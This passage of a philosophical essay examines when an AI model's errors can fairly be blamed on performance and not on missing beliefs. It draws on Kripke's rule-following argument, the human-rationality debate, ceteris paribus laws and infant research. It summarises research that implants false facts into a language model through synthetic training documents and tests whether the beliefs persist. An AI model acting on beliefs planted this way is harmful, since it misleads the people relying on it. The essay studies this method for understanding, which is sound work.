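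- **Use:** the model should rely on it in deciding what to output.

A representation can meet each standard to different degrees, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief. No single standard is enough. Earlier researchers had built probes that accurately detected true statements, but their data included "Paris is the capital of France" and no sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. The probes had evidently picked up something that merely coincided with truth in the original data. Coherence alone is also too weak, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could be as coherent as one of what is true.

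Researchers can test whether a network uses a representation by changing the representation and observing how the network behaves. If they make a network treat "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, it should stop recommending an umbrella for a walk in the rain. The probe that ranked "Volvo" above "BMW" in *Inside-Out* has not passed a test of this kind.

Herrmann and Levinstein require the internal representation to be coherent, whereas Ward and colleagues look for consistent answers. This difference matters for the performance explanation because a model could answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another while its representation marked the right answer as true both times. That would be good evidence that the model held the same belief both times and that something kept it from expressing that belief when it answered wrongly. If the representation changed with the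 wording, the belief would have changed too.

This check may not be possible yet. Herrmann and Levinstein cite Marks and Tegmark (2023), who found that the internal direction separating true from false statements seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities. If a probe's result changes when a statement is reworded, the probe might therefore be reading the wrong part of the model. Herrmann and Levinstein think that attributing beliefs to a model would be much less helpful if none of its representations met the four standards.

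### Beliefs that researchers put there

Researchers usually have to guess what a model learned in training. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) avoided some of this guesswork by implanting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The facts ranged from plausible news to claims that contradict basic science, such as an inverse cube law of gravity. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents that treated it as true, and the researchers trained Llama on them along with ordinary web text. They compared this method with a persuasive prompt and with direct edits to Llama's weights.

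The researchers first tested generality, or whether the model uses the fact where it is only indirectly relevant. One implanted fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models trained on the documents usually applied the implanted facts in such tasks, as did models given the persuasive prompt, but direct editing mostly failed. Facts that contradicted basic science were harder to implant by any method.

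The researchers then challenged the models by telling them that their training had included something false and that they should answer from first principles, asking them to find the errors in a text that assumed the false claim, and having Claude argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. Beliefs from the documents mostly survived these challenges, except for the least plausible ones, while models given the claim only in a prompt often abandoned it. Having a model think for longer made almost no difference. One model trained on the cake documents wrote that 350°F was the common advice and still chose 450°F.

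The scores may make the models look more decided than they were, because the researchers left out responses that did not clearly fit either version of the fact. Resistance to argument is also an odd sign of belief, since a reasonable person should give up a false belief when shown that it leads to contradictions, though people often don't. Stich describes participants who got false feedback on how well they could recognize genuine suicide notes, and who still believed it to some extent after the experimenters showed them that it was fixed in advance.

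Slocum and colleagues infer that the prompt never changed the models' underlying belief. But their standard probes, trained on ordinary true and false statements, mostly classified the prompted facts as true and the original facts as false. Perhaps the prompt changed the belief, and the later arguments, which were also text in the conversation, changed it back.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a small model to treat any fact in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge. They counted a response as showing belief only if it relied on the fact without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions about facts new to the model, the share of such responses rose from 9 to 86 percent after training on 10,000 other facts. But the model still gave up these facts under pressure more easily than facts trained into it directly. Sutradhar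 and Roger use "believes" to mean only that the model behaves as if it believes. Their measure is stricter than ordinary usage in one respect, since a person who tells you where she read something usually still believes it.

The model with the implanted law of gravity is the hardest to describe. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticize a text that stated it. A representationalist could say that the network now stores both laws and retrieves them in different situations. On Schwitzgebel's view, the model would be in between believing and not believing the inverse cube law, like Geraldine, and on Dennett's it would have no stable description. Anyone who explains the inconsistency as a performance error has to say which answer is the error. We can't tell from the training records, because the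 model learned both laws in training.

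## How can blaming performance make a belief attribution unfalsifiable?

Researchers could say that the model with the implanted law of gravity believes the true law, and that every answer using the false one is a performance error. If they explained every later wrong answer the same way, no answer would ever count against the belief. Philosophers and psychologists argued over a similar defense around 1980, when experiments seemed to show that ordinary people reason badly.

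### Four cards and four envelopes

The card puzzle that only 5 of 128 students solved is a version of the selection task, which Peter Wason introduced in 1966. *Rethinking Rationality* (Samuels, Stich and Tremoulet, 2012) describes a version with letters and numbers. The cards include an E, a 5 and a 4, and the rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an odd number on the other. Most people correctly turn over the E. Many also turn over the 5, which cannot break the rule whatever is on its back. A large majority leave the 4 alone, although a vowel on its back would break the rule.

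People do much better on some versions of the puzzle. Stich reports an experiment with envelopes and the rule that a sealed envelope has a fivepenny stamp on it. This version has the same logical form, and 22 of 24 participants solved it.

This success can support a performance explanation. People may know what would break an "if" rule, and abstract letters and numbers may keep them from applying that knowledge. But they may have only a narrower ability, such as spotting someone who hasn't paid enough postage. Some evolutionary psychologists hold that people do well on the versions that suit mental mechanisms for handling exchanges between people. In that case, failure on the letters and numbers shows a real gap in ability. Samuels and colleagues call the results a "bewildering pattern" because no obvious feature separates the versions people solve from the ones they fail. This makes it hard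 to say what obstacle a performance explanation should blame.

People with different knowledge can get similar scores. In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a bright philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about social justice as a student, and asked participants to rank several statements about her by probability. Of those with no training in statistics, 89 percent ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller", the same mistake that people made about the Republican lawyer. So did 85 percent of graduate students in decision science at Stanford's business school. The graduate students had presumably learned the rule they broke, so a performance explanation is plausible for them. It is less plausible for the first group, even though the two groups' scores were nearly the same.

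Guenther and Olson (2014), in *Sound mind, irrational behavior?*, point out that educated people who are paying attention make such errors, and make them in the same direction, so the errors are not random lapses. The paper attributes some errors in reasoning to limited working memory. But limited memory cannot excuse errors that persist even when a better strategy is available and easy to use, as when people's choices change with the wording of the options.

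### Cohen's defense of human reasoning

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen thought that no experiment of this kind could show human reasoning competence to be faulty. Stich reconstructs his argument in *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?* (1981) roughly as follows.

1. Our only evidence about how people ought to reason is intuition, meaning people's immediate, untaught judgments that particular inferences are right or wrong.
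2. A theory of how people ought to reason is the simplest set of rules that accounts for most of these judgments. It can ignore scattered exceptions, as a law of physics does.
3. A psychological theory of reasoning competence describes the ability that produces these same judgments, and it idealizes them in the same way.
4. The two theories therefore contain the same rules.
5. So people's competence cannot conflict with the rules they ought to follow. When their answers do, something such as inattention or limited memory must have interfered.

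Cohen accepts that people make mistakes but attributes every mistake to performance. Unlike Dennett, he doesn't hold that a thoroughly irrational system would have no beliefs. If a group of people turned out to have a different competence, he says, their intuitions would be evidence for revising the rules. On this view, the 123 students who failed the selection task had a sound competence, and would have had one even if all 128 had failed.

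Stich objects that Cohen assumes everyone has the same competence. Linguists expect French and Korean speakers to have different grammars, and they expect smaller differences between an Alabama sharecropper and an Oxford don. Competence in reasoning may vary too. Cohen briefly suggests that this competence is innate, but Stich replies that only evidence can settle the question, and that the experiments make large differences between people very plausible.

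If competences vary, step 4 yields a different set of correct rules for each competence. Cohen could say that each person's rules are right for that person, but then a foolish inference would be correct for anyone whose competence contained a foolish rule. He could say that the majority's rules are right, but there may be no majority, and a majority can be wrong. Most people probably ignore regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one, and Stich concludes that if they do, they reason badly about such cases.

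Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett proposed in 1980 that we judge an inference by the rules that experts accept after reflection. On this view, untrained people can have a faulty competence in statistics, just as they can in physics, and education can improve it. This raises the question of whether the experts could all be wrong, but it accounts for how we actually criticize one another's reasoning.

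The dispute also shows where the analogy with grammar fails. A native speaker's competence cannot be wrong about her own dialect, because the dialect has no standard outside its speakers. Stich notes that linguistics has no theory of which grammar people ought to have. But logic and history do have outside standards. Whether Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk doesn't depend on what a model has stored. Someone who applies the idea of competence to reasoning or facts therefore can't assume that the competence underneath the errors is sound.

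The language model BERT may be an example of unsound competence. Yetman explains that researchers found BERT used several shortcuts to judge whether one sentence follows from another, including accepting any conclusion made up of words from the first sentence. A system with this rule would infer "the cat chased the dog" from "the dog chased the cat". Its errors would come from the rule itself, not from slips in applying it.

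Researchers would repeat Cohen's mistake if they defined a model's beliefs as its considered answers, such as its most common answer after long thinking, and counted every other answer as a slip. The considered answers would then match the beliefs no matter what the model said. Using considered answers may be a reasonable way to choose an answer, but defining beliefs this way assumes the model has one settled belief instead of testing whether it does.

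### How do we know which answers are mistakes?

A researcher who wants to work out a model's competence by collecting its answers and removing the mistakes needs to know which answers are mistakes. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that identifying a speaker's mistakes already requires knowing what the speaker means.

Kripke develops an argument that he finds in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks for the sum of 68 and 57, and you answer 125. A skeptic suggests that the answer should have been 5, because until now you have used "plus" to mean a different operation, "quus":

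x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

The suggestion is absurd, but every sum you have ever done fits it. The skeptic asks what fact about you makes it false.

One reply is that what you mean depends on how you are disposed to answer. You are disposed to say 125, so you mean addition. Kripke objects that people are also disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes Smith, who regularly forgets to carry and so answers 28 when asked for 19 plus 19. We want to say that Smith means addition and gets it wrong. But if he means whatever operation his answers follow, he means "add without carrying", and 28 is the right answer to the question as he understands it. We can call 28 a mistake only if we have some other reason to think he means addition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's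 Wittgenstein* makes the same point about someone whose sums regularly come out one too low.

A language model that adds correctly up to ten digits but drops carries on longer numbers raises the same problem. It may have learned to add but run out of steps on long numbers, or it may have learned a procedure that matches addition only on short ones. If we discount the wrong answers as performance errors, the remaining answers fit addition perfectly in both cases.

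Philosophers have proposed several solutions. Jared Warren suggested in 2020 that we judge what a person means only by her answers in normal situations, when she is clearheaded and not drunk or exhausted. On his account, she means addition if she gives the sum in the overwhelming majority of these cases. He avoids an obvious circularity by defining "normal" without mentioning what she means. One objection, raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that she might still mean some other operation and be getting it wrong each time. That seems unlikely for people. The more practical problem is that Smith may forget to carry even when he is sober, and Warren's test would then imply that he means "add without carrying".

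Henry Jackman argues that meaning depends on all of a person's dispositions together. Smith might give a wrong answer to 19 + 19, then count two heaps of 19 marbles, get 38, and agree that his earlier answer was wrong. This seems like good evidence that he meant addition. Kripke's skeptic would reply that "count" could have a deviant meaning as well, and could make the same kind of reply to any further evidence. Most of us would accept the marble count as enough evidence, although that does not answer the skeptic.

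The philosopher David Lewis held that some operations are more natural than others. Quus does something different when the numbers get big, so it is less natural than addition and a less eligible meaning for "plus". This rules out quus, but it helps less with ordinary errors like Smith's, since adding without carrying is also fairly simple and uniform.

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies Kripke's argument to language models and concludes that a model trained only on a finite record of past uses cannot capture meaning. Taken strictly, this conclusion is too strong, because people also learn "plus" from a finite number of examples. But the argument does show that nobody can infer a model's competence just by removing the mistakes from its answers.

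### What counts as a malfunction in a trained network?

Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, summarizes a 1984 lecture in which Kripke applied the argument to machines. Every real calculator eventually breaks down, so none gives the correct product for every pair of numbers. We might say that a calculator still multiplies because it would always give the correct product if it did not malfunction. But a machine malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, and its physical properties don't settle what that is. A calculator that gives 0 for products of enormous numbers is malfunctioning if it is supposed to multiply, but working perfectly if it is supposed to perform "nultiplication", Burgess's name for an operation that matches multiplication up to some huge number and gives 0 after that.

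For an ordinary calculator, the designer's intentions decide the matter. They cannot decide it for an object that "fell from the sky", as Kripke put it, or for the brain, which no human designed. Burgess adds that evolution cannot take the designer's place because it has no purposes. On his view, a Darwinian can say that the heart pumps blood but not that it is for pumping blood.

Stabler's 1987 reply to Kripke, *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, defends the usual definition of physical computation and argues that it need not be circular. Buechner's *Does Kripke’s Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View* (2018) extends Kripke's argument to physical computers in general, but leaves open which of a computer's users gets to stipulate what it computes.

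Developers build a language model with aims in mind, and those aims set a standard for its outputs. If they want it to answer trivia questions truthfully, then "The Stone Roses" is a wrong answer to the question about the Boardwalk. But developers don't write the rules the network follows, and they generally don't know what a particular weight does, so their intentions don't show what is inside the model. If a factory wires a calculator to add when it was supposed to multiply, the calculator is defective, but it has no hidden ability to multiply. Likewise, a developer's clear intention can establish that a model's answer is wrong, but not that the model had the right answer and something blocked it.

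Training, instead of a designer, could set the standard for what counts as an error. Teleosemantics, a family of theories in philosophy, holds that what an internal state represents depends on its function, which comes from the history that selected it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies this to language models, where an arrangement of weights gets its function from its role in reducing errors during training. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that it counts as an error when a state has the function of representing one thing but becomes active for another. This is a promising answer to Kripke, since the standard comes from the model's history and not from the answers whose correctness is in question.

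Whether a wrong answer counts as an error depends on what training selects for. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) concludes, much as Hofweber and colleagues do, that pretraining does not select against false outputs as such, but later training can. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) likewise suggests that training on human feedback may supply a function that connects the model's states to the world. So the same wrong answer might be an error in a post-trained model but not in its base model.

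Selection does not always favor truth, either. Stich illustrates this for evolution with experiments in which researchers gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavor and then made them ill with radiation. The rats avoided that flavor afterwards. Wild rats probably fall ill mostly from causes other than food, in which case their inference that the food made them ill is usually wrong. It could still help them survive, because eating poison is much worse for them than avoiding harmless food. Training could likewise favor false answers. If it penalized "I don't know" more heavily than a wrong guess, it would select for confident guessing.

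Functions can also be ambiguous. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) reports the philosopher Jerry Fodor's objection that a thing's function does not settle exactly what it represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes a related difficulty, Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose a state inside a network becomes active for "keys" and "cabinets", and also for "lens". It might represent plural nouns and be wrong about "lens", or it might represent nouns ending in "s" and be right every time. Training history helps us choose between these descriptions if the data contained many sentences such as "The lens is cracked", because a state that tracked real plurals would have predicted the verbs better. If such sentences were rare, the history fits both descriptions.

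These theories also have an odd consequence for Swampman, the philosopher Donald Davidson's imagined being that is physically identical to an ordinary person but has no past. On the standard version of teleosemantics, Swampman's states represent nothing. A file of weights that matched a trained model's by chance would likewise represent nothing, so it could never be mistaken, even though it would give the same answers as the trained model. The philosopher Nicholas Shea relaxes the requirement of an evolutionary history so that learning also counts, but researchers who want to excuse a model's errors in this way still have to look at how it was trained.

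### The cost of an unlimited excuse

Suppose a model answers ten yes-or-no questions about where Oasis first played and gets seven right. It would get all ten right if it believed the fact and nothing interfered. To see whether its score is evidence of belief, we can compare how probable that score is under different hypotheses, assuming for simplicity that the answers are independent.

If the model believes the fact and interference spoils 10 percent of its answers, the probability of exactly seven right answers out of ten is 120 × 0.9⁷ × 0.1³, or 0.057. The 120 is the number of ways to choose which seven are right. If the model is guessing, the probability is 120 × 0.5¹⁰, or 0.117. The result is about twice as probable if the model is guessing.

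A defender of the belief could reply that nobody knows how often interference occurs, so the error rate could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. If every rate is equally likely, the probability of seven right answers out of ten is 1/11, or 0.091, the same as for any other score. This is equivalent to drawing one random number between 0 and 1 as the error rate and another for each question, where the model gets a question right if that question's number is higher than the error rate. The score then depends only on where the error rate ranks among the eleven numbers, and every rank is equally likely.

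| Right answers out of 10 | Belief, 10% error rate | Guessing | Belief, any error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.001 | 0.091 |
| 9 | 0.387 | 0.010 | 0.091 |
| 7 | 0.057 | 0.117 | 0.091 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.246 | 0.091 |
| 0 | under 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.091 |

Allowing any error rate protects a belief attribution from bad results, but it also weakens the support from good ones. Five right answers out of ten are about 165 times as probable under guessing as under belief with a 10 percent error rate, but less than three times as probable under guessing as under belief with any error rate. Ten right answers favor belief over guessing by about 357 to 1 if the error rate is 10 percent, but by only 93 to 1 if it can be anything.

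The last row is absurd. If the model gets every question wrong, the result favors "belief with any error rate" over guessing by 93 to 1, because the hypothesis allows for interference that makes every answer wrong. Such a model seems to have some information about the subject, but it is more likely to believe the opposite, or to be concealing its belief, than to hold the right belief and fail to express it ten times in a row.

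Even this hypothesis rules something out, because it assumes a single error rate for all the questions. After seven right answers out of ten, it predicts that the model will get the next question right with probability 2/3 (8/12). If the model then got only 10 of the next 100 right, that would count strongly against the hypothesis.

An excuse fitted to each error has even less content. The defender might say that the third question contained an unusual word, that the sixth was too long, and that the ninth asked for the fact in reverse. There are 1,024 possible patterns of right and wrong answers to ten questions, and an imaginative defender could find excuses for any of them. Suppose she doesn't say in advance which questions contain an obstacle, and we give each question an independent 50% chance of containing one. Every pattern then has a probability of 1/1,024. Her claim that the model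 believes that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk therefore leads to the same predictions as the claim that it is tossing a coin.

A performance explanation is an ad hoc excuse if someone adds it after a failure and it predicts nothing beyond that failure. Smolin and Wilder's warning about curves of any shape concerns the same problem. Any of the three excuses could be true. The one about the reversed question would be testable if the defender had stated it beforehand and applied it to every reversed question.

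### Skeptics can do the same

Someone who is sure that a model has no beliefs can explain away its successes just as freely, by saying that it used a cue in the wording, memorized the sentence, or got lucky. Each of these happens. BERT's shortcut, for example, produced right answers without a sound grasp of what follows from what. But that explanation is specific enough to predict errors on pairs of sentences that use the same words in a different order, whereas "it must have picked up on some pattern" predicts nothing.

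Suppose the skeptic says that the model lacks the belief but that tricks and luck could make it right at any rate from 0 to 100 percent. Every score from 0 to 10 again has a probability of 0.091. The skeptic and the defender who sets no limit on the error rate then agree on the probability of every possible score, so no test of this kind could favor either one.

*Agentic Large Language Models* connects the skeptic's mistake with what the primatologist Frans de Waal called anthropodenial, the refusal to credit animals with abilities like our own. Both mistakes were possible in the debate about human reasoning. Cohen could attribute the students' failures with the cards to interference, and a pessimist could attribute the 22 successes with the envelopes to familiarity with the post. To make either claim testable, its supporter would have to predict how people will do on a version of the task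 that nobody has tried.

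## When is it legitimate to blame performance?

Economists have to excuse exceptions too. According to one economic law, the price of a product rises when demand increases and supply stays the same. But the price may not rise if a natural disaster disrupts the market or if sellers haven't noticed the extra demand, and nobody could list everything else that might interfere. Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, use this law to explain a dilemma they take from the philosopher Marc Lange. If the law allows no exceptions, it is false. If it holds "unless something interferes", it seems to mean only that the price will rise unless it doesn't.

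Philosophers call such generalizations ceteris paribus laws, from the Latin for "other things being equal". Claims about beliefs and desires work the same way. A person who wants something will take steps to get it, unless she wants something else more. A model that believes Oasis first played at the Boardwalk will name Oasis when someone asks which band first played there, unless something interferes.

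### Excuses that explain something else

Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed in 1995 that such a law has content if independent factors can explain its exceptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws*, they compared the "other things being equal" clause to a cheque. Whoever states the law promises that every exception has an explanation, and the cheque is worthless if nobody can provide those explanations.

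On their account, a factor is independent if it also explains some other fact that neither follows logically from the exception nor results from it. Suppose a metal bar fails to expand when heated because someone is hammering on both ends. The hammering also explains the dents and the noise, so it is an acceptable excuse. A "temporary resistance to expansion" would not be acceptable, because it explains only the bar's failure to expand.

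Many performance explanations pass this test. Models receive words as tokens, which explains why they have miscounted the r's in "strawberry" and why they might have trouble with rhymes. The explanation "the model was confused" fails the test if the only sign of confusion is the wrong answer.

Earman and Roberts object that the test is too easy to pass. One supposed law that passes is that, other things being equal, all spherical bodies conduct electricity, although being a sphere has nothing to do with conducting electricity. A rubber ball is an exception, but its molecular structure explains both why it doesn't conduct and how it responds to heat. The same is true of every other sphere that doesn't conduct, so the law passes.

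The same trick works for beliefs. Suppose someone claims that a model believes Oasis first played in Liverpool, although it always answers Manchester. The model's weights explain each of these answers, as well as thousands of its answers on other subjects. Every exception therefore has an independent explanation, and the claim passes even though the supposed belief has no connection to what the model does.

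Earman and Roberts see no good way to add this connection to the definition, because they think we can tell which factors are relevant only if we already know the laws. But an experimenter can often find out whether one thing affects another without a definition of relevance. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes laws that exclude all interference from laws that compare two situations differing in one respect. Researchers can test a comparative law by randomly assigning cases to the two situations, which balances all the other factors, including unknown ones. This method could test whether reversing a question makes a model less accurate. It would not show that the model would answer correctly if nothing interfered, which is a claim of the first kind.

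Pietroski and Rey's test is also too strict in one respect. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz pointed out that it assumes every exception has a cause that determines it, but some processes are random. A language model that gives "Oasis" a probability of 0.9 will answer something else one time in ten, and there may be no further reason why it did so on a particular occasion. A performance explanation for a model should therefore account for how often it fails on a kind of question, but need not account for every error.

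### Six conditions

These arguments and the experiments on language models suggest that someone who blames performance should meet six conditions:

1. The explanation names the interfering factor, and researchers can detect this factor without checking whether the answer was wrong.
2. Removing the factor restores the right answer.
3. Removing the factor does not supply the answer.
4. The explanation predicts in advance which questions the model will tend to get wrong.
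5. Its supporter applies the same standard to successes as to failures, and to people as to models.
6. Its supporter states in advance how much failure would show that the belief or ability is absent.

An explanation that fails some of these conditions could still be true, since a model may have a belief that nobody has found a way to bring out. The conditions determine whether anyone has good reason to accept the explanation.

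Researchers should be able to detect a performance factor independently of the error it is meant to explain, which is a more practical form of Pietroski and Rey's requirement. For example, a researcher can see that a question reverses the order of a Wikipedia article before any model has answered it. If the only evidence that a wording is difficult is the model's wrong answer, the difficulty cannot explain the error.

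The spheres example shows that the factor must be relevant, and removing it tests whether it is. If a question contains an unusual word and the model still answers wrongly after the researcher replaces it, the word was not to blame. But a change can have side effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a new teaching method that gets better results only because its novelty motivates the teachers. Turning on a model's thinking also changes several things at once, including how much computation the model does and what text precedes its answer, so it helps to vary them separately, as Gekhman and colleagues did with their meaningless filler.

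If removing an obstacle to performance also supplies the answer, any model will look knowledgeable. Most hints give away part of the answer, and researchers can measure how much by trying the hint on facts the model probably never stored. Calderon and colleagues tested thinking this way and found that it recovered far fewer of the facts that models had not encoded than of those they had. If a hint helped equally with both groups of facts, its success would not be evidence that the model already knew the answer.

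The need for advance predictions comes from Earman and Roberts's worry about science in general. Astrologers can claim that a person's time of birth determines her personality, other things being equal, and that only a trained astrologer can tell when other things are equal. Lange thinks scientists differ from astrologers because they share a genuine understanding of when a law applies. Earman and Roberts reply that a whole scientific community could still quietly change what counts as interference as new data come in. The surest protection is to write down the interfering factors before the test.

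If we apply equal standards, we can't count every success as real and every failure as a slip, or the reverse. We must also judge an excuse for a model as we would judge the same excuse for a person. We excuse an adult who says "a tup of kea" only because we have heard her use both words correctly. A model with a comparable record on a particular fact deserves the same excuse. If its record is one completed sentence, we should be as cautious as we would be with a stranger who got one trivia question right.

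Lange gives a good example of what happens when there is no limit on excuses. A woman claims that she can run a four-minute mile. Each time she fails, she adds an exception, such as "except on this track" or "except on sunny Tuesdays in March", until her claim no longer commits her to anything. She doesn't have to list every possible exception, because Lange allows scientists to leave out interference that is too rare to matter for their purposes. Economists, for example, don't need to mention that a comet could destroy the market. But she should be able to name a set of ordinary conditions under which failure would count against her claim, as Nim's teachers could once they had chosen a language that didn't depend on his vocal tract.

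For a factual belief, a researcher might decide beforehand that the model lacks the belief if it fails most of ten varied questions with thinking turned on. Any such threshold is partly arbitrary, but setting it in advance prevents the researcher from moving it after seeing the results.

### An infant who looks in the wrong place

Even when an explanation does well on these conditions, a weak belief remains a strong alternative. A dispute about infants shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart.

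An experimenter hides a toy in one place several times, and an infant finds it there each time. The experimenter then hides it in a second place while the infant watches. Infants of eight or nine months often still reach for the first place. Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who discovered this, took it as a sign that they did not fully understand that objects continue to exist when out of sight.

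Adele Diamond later suggested that the infants cannot suppress a reach that has worked before, which is a performance explanation. Infants sometimes look at the correct location while reaching for the wrong one, which supports her explanation. But they also make the mistake after only watching someone hide the toy at the first location and reveal it again, when they have no successful reach to repeat.

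In *Rethinking Infant Knowledge* (1997), Munakata, McClelland and colleagues question the assumption that infants either have a given piece of knowledge or lack it. Infants of three and a half months look longer at events that would be impossible if a hidden object were still there, which suggests they expect it to be there. Yet infants do not retrieve hidden toys until about eight months. The usual explanation was that younger infants know where the toy is but cannot do one thing, such as pulling off a cloth, in order to do another.

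Munakata and colleagues tested this by keeping the action the same and changing only whether the infant could see the toy. They trained seven-month-olds to pull a towel that brought a distant toy within reach, then put either a transparent or an opaque screen in front of the toy. Half the trials had no toy, which showed how often infants pulled the towel for its own sake. They counted a retrieval when an infant pulled the whole towel out from behind the screen or touched the toy. With the transparent screen, infants averaged 5.1 retrievals in seven trials with a toy, and pulled the whole towel out on an average of 2.3 of seven trials without one. With the opaque screen, the averages were 3.2 and 2.5.

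The infants may have thought that the opaque screen was a wall that would stop the toy, or they may have needed to see the toy move to keep pulling. So in a second experiment, they pushed a button that made the toy slide to them under the screen. A third experiment gave them equal practice with both screens, in case they had learned only to fetch toys they could see. The table shows how many more retrievals (or button pushes) infants made, on average, in seven trials with a toy than in seven trials without one.

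| Experiment | Transparent screen | Opaque screen |
|---|---|---|
| Towel | 2.75 | 0.67 |
| Button | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Button, equal practice | 1.75 | 0.08 |

Each experiment had only 12 infants, and 33 others dropped out, mostly because they did not learn the action. Still, all three results are consistent with each other. Infants who could perform the action did not use it to get a toy they could no longer see, so the difficulty of the action cannot be the whole explanation.

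Someone who thinks the knowledge is intact can blame a failure on something else, such as poor memory or attention. Munakata and colleagues accept that such an account might fit the data. They object that its defenders tend to introduce a new deficit for each new finding, until the deficits explain everything and leave nothing for the supposed knowledge to explain.

They propose instead that an infant's representation of a hidden toy gets stronger with experience. A weak representation may be enough to make an infant look longer when the toy fails to reappear, but not enough to guide a reach. To show that this could work, they trained a small neural network to predict what would happen when a barrier moved in front of a ball and away again. Its prediction that the ball would reappear developed gradually, and at every stage it was weaker when the ball had been hidden for longer. Similarly,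 Diamond's infants under seven and a half months searched in the wrong place after a delay of less than two seconds, while 12-month-olds did so only after more than ten.

Munakata later built a network that makes the search error, described in *Infant perseveration and implications for object permanence theories* (1998). In this network, traces left by earlier hidings interact with a developing memory of where the toy is now. An infant whose memory of the new place is weak will reach for the old one, and this error does not conceal complete knowledge of the toy's location.

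The evidence for early knowledge is in dispute too. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* measured infants' surprise by the size of their pupils. It found that 18-month-olds expected a hidden object to be there, but found no sign that 10-month-olds did. Other studies, using looking times, have found such expectations in younger infants. Anyone who blames performance for failed reaches should also ask whether infants look longer for a simpler reason than knowledge, such as a preference for certain displays.

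### Weak or blocked?

The same two explanations are possible when a model correctly states where Oasis first played but cannot name the band that first played at the Boardwalk. Either the model has a strong belief that it can't use when the question is reversed, or its belief is weak and reverse questions require a stronger one, just as reaching for a hidden object requires a stronger belief from an infant than looking does. Both explanations predict that reverse questions will be harder and that thinking will help, so neither result can distinguish between them.

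Munakata's method suggests a better test that keeps the question format fixed and compares facts. A researcher could collect facts for which the model answers the direct question correctly, and divide them by whether it also answers the reverse question correctly. She would then ask only the direct questions and, after each correct answer, have a user confidently suggest a wrong one.

Compare the facts that the model can state in both directions with those that it can state only directly. If reversal blocks strong beliefs, it should affect only the reverse questions, so the model should keep its direct answers when challenged equally often in both groups. If the beliefs behind the failed reverse questions are weak, the model should abandon its direct answers more often in that group. Suppose it abandons 20 percent of its direct answers about the facts that it can state in both directions.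 A rate near 20 percent for the other facts would favor the blocking explanation, and a rate of 50 percent would favor the weakness explanation. An intermediate rate would suggest that some of the beliefs are weak and others are blocked.

This test needs no access to the model's weights, and the model's general tendency to agree with users affects both groups. The researcher should match the groups for type of answer, since a model may change a date more readily than a name. She should not match them for how famous the facts are, because facts that appear more often in training are likely to be stored more strongly, and matching would hide the difference she is looking for.

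Existing results on rare facts somewhat favor the weakness explanation. Thinking narrows the gap between rare and famous facts but does not close it, as one would expect if models hold rare facts less strongly. But rare facts may also appear in fewer wordings and in only one order, so an obstacle could affect them more often.

Researchers who control the training data could separate the effects of strength and order. They could invent facts, vary how many documents state each one, and always give the two names in the same order. If correct reverse answers became more common as the number of documents increased, strength would be at least part of the explanation. If they stayed at zero however often the model saw the fact, the explanation would be a missing link from the second name to the first rather than a weak belief. The model seems to lack this link for the invented celebrities in the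 reversal curse experiments.

### Four verdicts

The table applies the six conditions to four kinds of failure. The verdicts cover only the version of each explanation that the evidence best supports.

| | Unanswered reverse questions | Shuffled-alphabet analogies | Correct definitions misapplied | Framing effects in weak models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor is detectable | Yes, the order of the source text | Yes, trouble with counting | Only for rhymes | Yes, the wording of the choice |
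| Removing it works | Often, with thinking | Yes, with code | Not shown | Partly |
| Removal does not supply the answer | Yes for thinking, no for a list of options | Yes, if the model writes the code | Nothing to test | Yes |
| Predicts failures in advance | For groups of questions | It could, from the type of error | No | For new cases, less well for new wordings |
| Same standard for successes and people | Mostly | Yes | No | Yes |
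| Stopping point | Only for whether the fact is stored | Possible: failure even with code | Impossible without a factor | Possible: answers that no degree of belief predicts |
| Verdict | Legitimate for facts that thinking recovers | Legitimate for finding the rule | Not legitimate so far | Legitimate where one degree of belief predicts the answers well |

Among factual failures, those on reverse questions offer the strongest case for blaming performance. The obstacle is clearly defined, and 12 of the 13 models that Calderon and colleagues tested had lower recall when questions reversed the order of the text. Thinking raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, as expected if thinking removes an obstacle that mainly affects reverse questions. But GPT-5 answered most reverse questions about encoded facts without thinking, so reversal alone does not predict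 which ones it will miss.

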